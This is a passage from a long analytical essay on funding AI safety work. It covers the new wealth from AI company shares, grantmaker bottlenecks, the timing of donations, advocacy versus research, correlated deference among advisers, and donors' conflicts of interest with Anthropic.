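The $37 billion is for every cause, not just AI safety. *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively*, from the global development think tank CGD, proposes uses for more than that entire sum in poor countries alone. Anthropic says much of its safety research will stay in-house and that the Public Benefit Fund is meant for other kinds of giving. The OpenAI Foundation has a programme on AI resilience, which deals with the problems that more capable AI will bring, but it also has one on health and life sciences (Associated Press, 2026).

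The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. If donors spend 1.5% of the $370 billion each year and 5% of that goes to AI safety, the field gains about $280 million a year, roughly a quarter of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. If they spend 10% and a fifth of that goes to AI safety, the field gains $7.4 billion a year. Both scenarios use invented shares, but neither looks absurd. Berger expects historically large increases in giving to AI safety.

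The money may also disappear when the field needs it. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that much of the next funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies will come from shares in those companies. If the shares fall, the budget for scrutiny falls too, even if the systems are as dangerous as before. A group that hires 50 people on the basis of a revocable pledge takes a larger risk than one that already has the money to hire them.

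### Whether grantmakers are scarcer than money

In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the field had too few people to direct its money. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, including some investments, but that very few advisers could find and check projects for them. He estimated that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

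Scott Alexander, who has sometimes been a recommender for the SFF, replied that he could immediately name five groups that could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The SFF hires people for a month or two, and they move millions of dollars to groups like these. Alexander asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if this works, and why the SFF exists if it doesn't.

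Muehlhauser answered the next day without discussing the five groups individually. He gave four reasons why a good group might still have a funding gap. These reasons have very different consequences for another donor.

| Muehlhauser's reason | What it would mean for another donor |
|---|---|
| The group wants a wider range of funders, and other money is scarcer | A donation is especially useful and may unlock more |
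| Extra spending would do some good but falls below Coefficient Giving's funding bar | A donation adds money, but to a weaker opportunity |
| The group's room for more funding grew after a recent grant, and staff can't keep checking | A donation may fill a real gap until the next review |
| The group is waiting for staff to consider a renewal or expansion | A donation may mainly bring the money forward |

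An outsider usually can't tell which reason applies. Another participant noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of Alexander's five groups, most of them within the previous year. Larks, who used to review AI safety charities, suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the SFF which reason applies to each applicant. Individual donors would also benefit if they could see the answers.

Marcus Abramovitch, another participant in the discussion, doubted that the field needed many more grantmakers. He estimated that it had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten people, each grantmaker has only about three organisations to assess, and many of the grants are renewals. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the ratio leaves out people who would join the field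 if someone funded them. Abramovitch was unconvinced, and argued that if there is plenty of money and too few projects, some grantmakers should perhaps start doing the work themselves.

Part of the disagreement is about two different kinds of grant. Adding $10 million to an established group takes little work if the funder already trusts it. Muehlhauser's team increasingly looks for missing organisations, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies, and then tries to find people to found them, which takes much more staff time per dollar. Muehlhauser and Alexander could therefore both be right, but if so, the shortage of grantmakers is a poor reason to leave good existing groups short of money.

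The shortage also changes the displacement calculation. If Coefficient Giving's staff have already investigated a group, a donor who funds it frees money but hardly any staff time, and the freed money may sit unused for a while. If the donor funds the group before the investigation starts and tells the staff, they can spend the time it would have taken on something else. The earlier donation may be more useful even though the group receives the same amount.

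### Giving now or later

Coefficient Giving thinks that money today is worth more to an organisation than the same amount in two years, because later funding can't make up for lost hiring and planning time. Berger sees a similar reason for donors with available cash to spend faster, because the best funding gaps may be fewer once new donors arrive and the field needs organisations that can use the larger sums well. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so donors with cash have some months before that competition begins.

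Consider a donor who could give $100,000 now or invest it for two years at 7%, which would turn it into about $114,500. There is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives in the meantime and makes the donation useless. If it doesn't arrive, new donors will have taken so many of the best opportunities that the next dollar does half as much good:

$114,500 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ $46,000

Waiting is therefore worth less than half as much as giving now. If the new donors never appear, the last factor no longer applies, and waiting is worth about $92,000, only slightly less than giving now.

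The donor might also learn something by waiting. To justify the delay, better information would have to make the donation more than twice as effective in the first case, but only about 9% more effective in the second. A 9% improvement is quite plausible for someone who knows little about the field today and has time to study it. Savings held outside AI companies would also be useful if AI shares collapsed and groups lost their funding.

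The choice is more complicated for AI company employees. Their shares may rise most if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety work may be most urgent. But if they wait to sell, it may be too late to train researchers or build an organisation. Putting the shares into a donor-advised fund settles the tax question, but not when to spend the money. A fund that pays out 20% of its balance each year still holds about half the money after three years, before any investment gains, which may be too slow if powerful AI arrives soon.

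### Where a smaller donor may do better

Coefficient Giving said in 2025 that it could typically point outside funders to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety spending. The estimate is more than a year old, and Coefficient Giving published it while trying to attract co-funders. It was also mainly addressing donors who give at least $250,000 a year, so someone with $5,000 can't assume that the same advantage applies.

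Individual donors have an advantage partly because they can fund work that large foundations can't or won't. The essay *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* asks individuals to give to lobbying groups rather than research. US law lets donors deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity from their taxable income but limits how much the charity can lobby. A 501(c)(4) group can lobby without limit, but donors get no deduction. Private foundations face extra rules when they fund these groups, and some avoid political disputes to protect their reputations.

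The essay compares the $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025 with more than $105 million spent by 11 large technology companies. Companies of that size lobby about many things besides AI, so the figures exaggerate the gap in AI lobbying. The essay also counts only three policy grants among 158 that Coefficient Giving listed for 2025, but a reader quickly named five more. Some lobbying groups also have rich supporters. For example, Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

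Taxes can reduce the benefit of giving to a lobbying group. For a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity, the first $25,000 brings no federal deduction and the rest saves tax at 35%:

($1,000,000 − $25,000) × 0.35 = $341,250

Giving the charity $1 million costs the donor $658,750 after the tax deduction. A lobbying group would get only $658,750 for the same cost, so it has to do about 1.5 times as much good with each dollar to match the charity. Someone with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 gets no deduction for either gift, so a dollar to either group costs the same. If an Anthropic employee has a three-for-one match, a charity gets $4 for every $1 the employee gives. If the match excludes lobbying groups, as corporate schemes often do, a lobbying group has to do more than four times as much good per dollar to be the better choice, even before counting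 the tax deduction.

Dickens, whose *Where I Am Donating in 2025* called advocacy much more neglected than technical research, agreed with the essay's general argument but thought it made the wrong distinction. Several advocacy groups, including PauseAI US and Palisade, are ordinary charities, and he thought nearly all of those he named were short of money too, though he wasn't sure they still would be a year later. The new wealth may help these charities sooner than it helps lobbying groups, because donor-advised funds mostly can't support 501(c)(4) work and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund won't pay for lobbying.

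Independence is another reason to accept many smaller donations. A policy group may be more persuasive if its money comes from people its audience trusts. Conservative groups benefit from recognisably conservative funders, and European groups from European ones. Donors with these backgrounds can give such groups credibility that Good Ventures can't, however much it spends. Some groups don't accept small donations, though. ControlAI, for example, accepted only donations of $100,000 or more.

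Donors may add the most by funding early projects run by people they know. Muehlhauser's team closed one of its open calls for proposals to make time for founding new organisations, so some applicants have one fewer place to seek funding. For example, a donor might pay $20,000 for a three-month trial that has a 10% chance of succeeding and attracting a $1 million grant. If the project would use that million twice as well as the funder's next-best choice, the trial's expected gain is equivalent to $100,000 of the funder's ordinary grants. If there was an even chance that someone else would have paid for the trial, the expected gain falls to $50,000, which is still two and a half times the trial's cost.

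A donor considering an unfunded project needs to know why it has no money. It may be too new for a busy grantmaker to have noticed. But several funders may have rejected it as weak or even harmful, which is the situation the unilateralist's curse describes. The donor can ask the founder which funders have said no, what reasons they gave, and what the project will do without the donation.

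## Deference, insularity and conflicts of interest

Estimates, scores and panels all depend on somebody's judgement, so a donor also needs to know how many people formed their own opinion and what might have biased them. If four funders have refused a project, for example, the refusals may reflect only one person's judgement, because three funders copied the fourth or all four asked the same adviser.

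### When ten opinions count as one

To defer is to adopt someone else's conclusion because that person probably knows better. Suppose a donor thinks a research group has an even chance of being worth funding, and that advisers are twice as likely to endorse a good group as a bad one. Ten advisers endorse this group. If each of them examined it separately, every endorsement doubles the odds that it is good:

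2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1

The donor hears the same ten names whether or not nine of those people copied the tenth, but if they did, there is still a one-in-three chance that the group is a poor choice.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between. If ten people's estimates have equally large errors, and the errors of any two people have the same correlation, the average of the ten is worth this many independent estimates:

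10 ÷ (1 + 9 × correlation)

If the correlation between opinions is 0.2, ten opinions are worth 3.6 independent ones. If it is 0.5, ten are worth 1.8, and even a hundred are worth slightly less than two.

The prices per basis point had this problem, and so does a more recent claim about politics. In 2025 Green-Lowe estimated that AI governance in the United States had 3.6 researchers for every advocate. A former employee of his Center for AI Policy repeated the figure as roughly three to one in an essay on why the group had closed. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, used 3.6 again. All three figures come from Green-Lowe's count, so someone who reads all three sources could easily think the ratio is better established than it is.

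The head of CeSIA also argues that policymakers change their minds when several independent voices tell them the same thing, so funders should stop treating repetition as waste and advocacy groups should agree on a few common demands. This is probably good advice for advocates, but a minister who hears the same demand from ten groups that agreed on it together learns much less than one who hears ten separate opinions.

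Deference is often sensible, though. A donor with a full-time job knows less than a grantmaker who has read a thousand applications, and will probably do better by copying that grantmaker than by spending an evening on research. But if the donor then recommends the group to friends, they may mistake this for a second opinion. Donors can avoid that by saying whose advice they followed and whether they checked any of it. Carlsmith recalls that his team at Open Philanthropy didn't expect most people to study its long reports on AI, but hoped that a few would and that others could at least spot-check them.

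Funders could measure how much they defer by asking reviewers to score applications before seeing anyone else's view, and to list the people they consulted. Green-Lowe believes many of the Washington advisers funders consult are quite junior, such as first-time congressional fellows. If several funders consulted the same few fellows, the funders' refusals reflected fewer independent opinions than they seemed to.

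### Green-Lowe's counts

Green-Lowe based his ratio on organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He counted people with titles such as "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, those with titles such as "communications director" as advocates, and some managers as half of each. He arrived at 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates.

Green-Lowe left out technical researchers, government staff and most professors, as well as the ten people at his own group, which was about to close. Counting all ten as advocates would have lowered the ratio of researchers to advocates to 3.1. He also considered that researchers do some advocacy. If they spend a tenth of their time on it and are half as effective as professionals, the ratio is still nearly three to one. He didn't publish the list, because some organisations avoid being known as AI safety groups, but he offered to show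 it to people with a good reason to see it.

Green-Lowe thinks the ratio of researchers to advocates in AI policy should be reversed. He compares a researcher to a surveyor, who is very useful to a thousand builders but not much use to two. The comparison depends on advocates already knowing what to ask for. Green-Lowe believes they do, and listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed but nobody had worked out in detail or promoted. People who think those policies are too weak, or could backfire, have more reason to keep paying for research.

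He then examined the staff who make AI safety grants at the five main funders. To count as an expert in political advocacy, someone needed several years of full-time work in politics or government, including at least one job persuading others to adopt a position. He found one clear case, five doubtful ones and ten people with a little experience:

Advocates: 1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5

Fifteen people had mainly done academic-style research, a category in which he included recent graduates. He added half of each doubtful case and half of three people with a little political experience:

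Researchers: 15 + (5 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.5) = 19

That makes 3.8 researchers for every advocate. The ratio depends heavily on the five doubtful cases, falling to 2.2 if all of them are advocates and rising to 8.6 if all are researchers. Researchers outnumber advocates either way.

The staff may be alike in other ways. When Muehlhauser named four colleagues whom Coefficient Giving had hired early in their careers, a reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

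### Bias or a reasoned preference

Green-Lowe suspects that grantmakers favour research because they understand it and like the people who do it. Open Philanthropy itself warned in 2016 that its approach could leave decisions to "an intellectually insulated set of people who reinforce each others' views". Funders consult outsiders, but Green-Lowe thinks this is a weak safeguard because a grantmaker can ignore an outside adviser without consequence, whereas overruling a manager may damage a career or a friendship.

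The similarity between his two ratios doesn't show that one caused the other. A field with three or four researchers for every advocate will produce grantmakers in about the same proportion, even if nobody is biased. Funders also have good reason to be cautious about lobbying. Failed research mostly wastes money, whereas clumsy lobbying can make AI safety a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that lasts for decades.

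The former employee of the Center for AI Policy at first assumed that funders were mostly opposed to advocacy. After talking to people who knew the funders, the employee concluded that most were willing to fund it but set a very high bar. The employee also came to see the group's own mistakes as more important. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lost two founding members early on. In two years the group held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and persuaded three offices to change draft bills, but the employee conceded that nobody really knows what difference it made. The group's failure to raise money is therefore weak evidence of bias.

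Opinion in the field may also be changing. The head of CeSIA cites a February 2026 survey in which AI safety leaders put advocacy, policy and governance among their top priorities. Critics can reply that spending doesn't yet match these priorities. The former employee was 90% confident that direct advocacy received between 1% and 15% of AI safety money, and someone familiar with the field's funding gave a best guess of 2.5%.

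Funders could test for bias by asking researchers and experienced lobbyists to rate the same anonymous applications, half for research and half for advocacy. If each group preferred its own kind of work, that would show that their backgrounds affect their judgement, but not which group was right. If the lobbyists also preferred the research, Green-Lowe's explanation would look much weaker.

### When one funder dominates

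A single funder's blind spots matter more when applicants have no other source of funding. Suppose any funder has a 20% chance of wrongly dismissing a good approach. With one funder, a fifth of good approaches get no money. With three funders who judge independently, only 0.8% are dismissed by all of them. But if two of the three defer to the first, a fifth still go unfunded. Having more funders also makes it more likely that a harmful project will find a backer, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

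Coefficient Giving accepts that it has too large a share of the field's funding. In a statement quoted in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, it asked other donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Transformer points out that this won't work if newly rich Anthropic employees leave their decisions to Coefficient Giving. Many of these employees may think alike anyway. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as registered from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

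A dominant funder can also discourage criticism without asking anyone to keep quiet, because groups that hope for a renewal have a reason to be polite. When Apart Research, a small AI safety organisation, had to raise money at short notice, it blamed this partly on "somewhat limited engagement" from Open Philanthropy and said it had been "somewhat unlucky" with the depth of its reviews. Green-Lowe read this as a polite way of saying the group had no idea why it wasn't getting more money. He published his own, much blunter criticism when his group was already closing.

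The best-known account of this pressure is *Democratising Risk*, a December 2021 paper by the existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. They argued that the field had built its study of catastrophe on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines longtermism with the hope that technology will give humanity a vast future. Most people don't share this outlook, yet it influences which dangers researchers study and which remedies they propose, and some of those remedies could be dangerous too. Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to study how humanity might die out separately from theories about why that would be bad. They also wanted it to recruit a wider range of people and make its policy recommendations more democratic.

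Cremer wrote in an accompanying post that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators over the paper. Some senior scholars had privately warned them that people who criticised central figures in effective altruism could lose their funding. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether this fear was justified. Many readers on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed the post, while others thought the paper was poorly argued and that early reviewers might have disliked it for that reason. The next year, effective altruists offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of the movement. But these were one-time payments, and a researcher who offended the main funder could lose years of income.

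The case for democracy is stronger for laws on AI than for research grants. A law binds everyone, so the values of a few donors shouldn't settle what it contains, but a vote would be a poor way to choose which of two interpretability teams to fund.

Other critics have stayed anonymous. A group writing as "Omega" said signing their names would be professionally unwise. In March 2023 they argued that Redwood Research had produced too little for the more than $20 million it had received from Open Philanthropy, and that it lacked senior machine learning researchers. They also listed personal ties between the two organisations, including Karnofsky's seat on Redwood's board. Redwood's leaders replied that they shared many of the concerns, disagreed with others, and were trying to produce more research. Coefficient Giving's staff have since recommended at least $70 million for Redwood. An outsider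 can't easily tell how much of that reflects better work and how much reflects continued trust between people who know each other.

Plenty of harsh criticism appears on the movement's own forum, often with many upvotes. This shows that some people feel free to speak, but not how many others don't. An outside organisation could survey grantees anonymously about whether they had held back a criticism for fear of losing money. Funders could also publish how many of their public critics they later supported.

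### Friends, colleagues and shareholders

AI safety is a small field, so the people who know an applicant best are often friends or former colleagues. One LTFF manager described the fund's usual practice as a compromise. Managers would always recuse themselves if the applicant was a romantic partner, very likely if it was an employer or housemate, and probably if it was a close friend. For weaker ties, they would normally disclose the connection and take part. A stricter rule would remove some favouritism, but it would also exclude many of the people who could tell when an impressive proposal came from a weak applicant.

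The ties to Anthropic are closer and involve more money. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired Karnofsky, whose wife is the company's president. He led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Under the new version, outside reviewers of safety claims should have no financial interest in Anthropic, according to Transformer. Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to do such reviews.

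Those non-profits have different rules on taking money from AI companies and their staff. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI does accept money from large AI companies. When Transformer checked in March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on donations from AI companies' employees. Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, and Longview has given money to its publisher. The article disclosed the Coefficient Giving funding when it was published, and the editors added the Longview funding later.

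Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, were early investors in Anthropic. In early 2025 they moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a non-profit so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes at length from the New York Times article that reported this. The couple's spokesman wouldn't name the non-profit. Moskovitz, who had been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down.

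The transfer removes the personal profit, but the money available for good causes may still depend on Anthropic's share price. Effective altruists have an unusual reason to care about that, because their own method tells them to count it. Suppose a non-profit holds $5 billion of Anthropic shares and is considering a $1 million grant to a campaign for a strict AI law. The campaign has a 1% chance of success, and the law would cut Anthropic's value by 10%:

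$5 billion × 0.01 × 0.10 = $5 million

This expected loss raises the campaign's full cost from $1 million to $6 million. At Zhang's lower price, the campaign now has to avert six microdooms instead of one. If the law would lower the risk by one percentage point, as in Larsen's example, the campaign averts 100 microdooms in expectation, which is still far more than six. But that percentage point is a guess, and someone who stands to lose $5 million for good causes may guess too low without noticing.

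Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is tied even more closely to the company's growth. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) says the board may add 2% of the company's shares to the fund's initial 5% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the board did so after the first such rise, the fund's holding would be worth 2.1 times as much (1.5 × 7 ÷ 5). A non-profit hoping for a grant from the fund would therefore have more to gain from Anthropic's growth than an ordinary shareholder.

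### Whether these ties change decisions

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. A refusal alone can't establish this, since many people who own no AI shares also think campaigning for a halt is a mistake. Moskovitz's call for Anthropic to slow down also counts against the simplest version of the charge, as does the "acrimonious split" that *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports between Anthropic and parts of the safety movement that helped create it.

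A commenter on the former employee's essay suggested that a funder whose founders think well of an AI company may hire grantmakers who sincerely agree, just as newspaper owners rarely need to tell journalists what to write because they hire people who already share their outlook. This explanation doesn't require anyone to act from greed. Owning AI shares also doesn't stop every donor from supporting critics. Another commenter pointed out that the SFF, whose money comes mostly from Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, had funded both the Center for AI Policy and PauseAI.

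Shared beliefs and shared money are also hard to separate, because the beliefs came first. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, treats the founders' long involvement with effective altruism as a reason for distrust. He notes that Dario Amodei was already writing for GiveWell in 2010 about how to choose between health charities. Pollard reports that Amodei and another founder, Jared Kaplan, discussed which causes do the most good on a car journey when they were doctoral students. This history makes it less likely that the founders took up philanthropy to protect Anthropic. But it also means they and the people judging Anthropic may have learned the same mistakes from each other.

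A fair test of whether a conflict of interest affects a donor's decisions would compare how the donor treats critics of different companies. If someone with Anthropic shares funds campaigns against OpenAI but turns down equally good campaigns against Anthropic, the shares are a likely explanation. Outsiders cannot currently run this test because few donors publish their refusals.

Donors can test their own judgment by replacing Anthropic's name with a competitor's when they read an application, and asking whether they would still reject it. Selling their Anthropic shares and investing in something unrelated to AI would do more, because their budget would no longer depend on the company's success. Donors who can't sell yet could promise a fixed sum for several years to a panel whose members own no AI shares, and let the panel choose which critics to fund. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford,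 told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, but that he would still be very enthusiastic about Anthropic's employees spending money to improve their own industry, because they know it better than anyone. A panel would lose some of that knowledge unless it could question the employees without giving them a vote.
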